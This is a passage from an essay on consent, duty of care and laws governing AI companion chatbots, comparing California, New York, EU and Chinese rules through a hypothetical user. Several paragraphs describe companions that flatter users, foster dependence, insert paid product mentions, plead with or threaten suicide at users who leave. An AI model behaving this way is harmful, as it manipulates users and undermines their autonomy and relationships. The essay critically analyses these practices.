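None of this produces consent, because even a small influence is unauthorised if Mira never agreed to it. But a limit would give the company something definite to tell her on day 1. When the company estimates that users like her are close to the limit, it could also tell her so and ask for her consent again, which is a better reason for a pop-up than another month having passed.

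### Duties that don't depend on consent

A patient who signs a consent form allows a surgeon to operate, but the surgeon still has to operate carefully. Likewise, a company may owe Mira a duty of care whichever style she picks. That duty would require the company to look for foreseeable harm before releasing a style, keep watching for harm afterwards, and act on what it finds. This would protect users equally, whether or not they had read the menu of styles.

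*The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini et al., 2024) draws on four values to consider what makes a relationship between a person and an AI assistant appropriate: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. Since autonomy is only one of these, a user's free choice can't show by itself that the relationship is appropriate. One risk the paper lists is that an assistant makes people depend on it when its developer isn't adequately committed to meeting their needs. GPT-4o's devoted users had roughly this complaint.

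Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the British trial, and other colleagues argued in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) that an AI has to behave well within a relationship that keeps altering what its user wants. They describe conflicts within a person, such as between feeling better now and doing better later, or between enjoying an AI's company and keeping up human friendships. Mira can face such a conflict even if the assistant does everything she asks. It may comfort her every evening while she gradually stops ringing her friends. A duty of care could reasonably forbid the company to reward its models for keeping her talking, since that would push her towards one side of the conflict, but it wouldn't entitle the company to decide how many friends she needs.

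Narrower duties can deal with particular abuses. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) wants the law to ban undisclosed advertising in conversations with AI companions. If Mira mentions that she's sleeping badly and the assistant recommends a mattress because its maker paid for the mention, her liking for friendly chat doesn't make that acceptable. The same reasoning would support a ban on companions that plead with people who try to leave. A company can stop both practices without making its assistant less warm, so these limits are easier to defend than a limit on warmth itself. However, they don't address the slower changes in users' preferences that ordinary warmth may cause.

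### What the laws require

Several governments now regulate companion chatbots, though few of their rules concern how an adult chooses a style.

| Law | Disclosure | Dependence | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | AI notice if a reasonable person would be misled | Break reminders for known minors | Suicide protocol; measures against sexual material for known minors |
| New York, Article 47 | Notice that the user isn't talking to a human | No separate rule | Suicide protocol |
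| New York, Article 48, from 1 January 2027 | No separate notice | Covered through bans on features | Twelve banned kinds of feature, unless an age check shows the user is an adult |
| EU AI Act | AI notice unless it is obvious | Only where it meets the tests for banned manipulation or exploitation | Ban on harmful manipulative techniques |
| China's interim measures | AI notice | Ban on inducing dependence through excessive catering; warnings | Ban on addiction as a design goal; easy exit |

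California's SB 243 became law in October 2025. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature (2025), its purpose is to address "emotional manipulation risks", but its duties are mostly about disclosure and crises, and none of them limits how much a chatbot may flatter an adult. Under the text of the law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), an operator must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and refer users in crisis to help. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

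California's later additions focus on children. In August 2026, the state Assembly passed SB 1119, a children's safety bill that would amend SB 243's main section, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed legislation requiring developers to assess their models' risks to children and undergo an independent audit, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

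New York's Article 47, whose text is in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), protects users of any age. The operator must tell users that they aren't communicating with a human. It must do this at the start of an interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day, and every three hours if the interaction continues. Operators that violate the law face penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Mira already knows she isn't talking to a human, and the notice wouldn't tell her that the AI's style may change what she wants, which she most needed to hear on day 1.

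Mira might not get the notice anyway. Article 47 excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help. The maker of a general assistant could argue that this exclusion covers its product, however personal Mira's evening conversations with it are. California's exemption is narrower because it covers only bots that people use solely for such purposes.

New York went much further when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Article 48 on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) bans a list of "unsafe" features that reads much like a definition of relational style, including flattery, sycophancy, claims to feel human emotions, hints of a personal relationship and unprompted questions about the user's feelings. An assistant also may not draw on personal matters the user mentioned more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. The law covers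 nearly any general chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, and each violation can cost up to $25,000.

Adults can still use these features, but only after the operator has checked their age, and ticking a box to say they're over 18 isn't enough. Of the five elements of informed consent, this check tests only part of one, competence. A 40-year-old who proves her age passes even if she picks a flattering companion without reading the menu.

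Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they meet certain conditions. The techniques must materially distort someone's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An AI companion that threatens to kill itself if its user leaves might meet these conditions. Mira's assistant almost certainly doesn't, since a friendly tone isn't obviously a manipulative technique and she has suffered no identifiable significant harm.

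*The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) argues that the Act is poorly suited to harms that develop over time, within a relationship, and perhaps without anyone intending them. The paper also points out that some vulnerabilities emerge only through use. The Act separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. Someone who was fine on day 1 but dependent by day 90 may fit none of these categories.

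China's rules deal with dependence most directly. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants and similar tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the duties. Providers may not cater to users so excessively that they induce dependence and damage real relationships, and they may not make addiction or the replacement of social life a design goal. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not prolong the conversation. Where they can, providers must also give advance notice before closing a service. GPT-4o's users might have welcomed such notice, but the rule doesn't cover changes of style.

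If a provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must remind the user, with a pop-up or similar notice, that she is talking to an AI. It must also give a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins say this applies to dependent users, but in City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), it applies to continuous use by anyone. A ban on "excessive" catering leaves a lot to the regulator's judgement. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone's life or health has suffered, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

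The Chinese measures also touch on the feedback loop. A company needs a user's separate consent before it trains models on sensitive personal information from her conversations, unless other laws or regulations provide otherwise. This rule protects her data, and perhaps some of her privacy, but it doesn't require the company to train on a better signal than her instant approval.

Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, contrasts a draft of the Chinese rules with the earlier American laws, which let users choose the form of artificial intimacy and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. Article 48 has since narrowed the difference for minors, but the difference largely remains for adults.

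None of these laws lets a company defend itself by showing that the user chose the style. Article 48 is the most explicit. It bans chatbots from offering minors personal opinions or emotional appeals, even when the user asks for them, and voids any contract that waives liability. The preamble to the EU Act mentions explicit consent, but as an example of the safeguards for lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy. New York's law no longer forbids the features once an adult has passed the age check, so a company would hardly need a defence there.

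General consumer law may matter more to Mira than any of the chatbot laws. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that it had deceived adults. No court has decided those claims yet. But courts could apply a law against deception to a company that promised a change of tone while knowing that the style also led to more mistakes, and they wouldn't need a theory of where preferences come from.

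### The objection from paternalism

Mira might resent these safeguards. She's an adult who likes a friendly assistant, and the best available trial found no measurable damage to people's health. She could say that a government or company that makes the assistant colder for her own good is treating her like a child. Teo and colleagues take this concern seriously, noting that AI companions can support people's autonomy by helping them find connection and develop their identity. Restrictions may also be hardest on people with nobody else to talk to.

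Broad rules can also cause unintended harm. In 2025, Newsom vetoed another chatbot bill, AB 1064. In a message published by the California Legislature, he supported its aim of protecting minors but objected that its restrictions were so broad that they might have unintended effects. Under New York's new law, an adult who doesn't want to prove her age will get an assistant that can't ask about her health based on what she told it the day before.

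The objection is weak against many of the safeguards, because they don't override anyone's choice. Telling Mira about long-term effects or letting her ask for more disagreement gives her more control. A rule against pleading protects her decision to leave. Even a ban on training for dependence mainly restricts the company, and she might well have asked for it on day 1.

Supporters of regulation can also reply that users won't be left alone even if the law does nothing, because the company still decides which style to make the default and which ratings to train on, and those decisions shape what users later want. Mira's present preference isn't independent of the company, even if the government doesn't interfere with it.

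That reply is correct but incomplete, because regulators influence people too. A legal requirement for neutral defaults would lead millions of users to like neutral assistants, and officials could then cite those users' satisfaction as proof that the rule was right. So regulators should have to meet the standard they set for companies, by saying what a rule is meant to prevent and checking whether the rule prevents it.

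The hardest case for the regulator is a user who has read the evidence, spent a month with a cooler style and still wants an assistant that calls her darling and says it missed her. She understands the choice, and nobody is pressing her to make it. Stopping her would require evidence that the style seriously harms people like her, and the trials so far haven't found such harm from warmth in general. It would be easier to justify banning a companion that threatens suicide when she says goodnight, even if she had once ticked a box allowing such threats.
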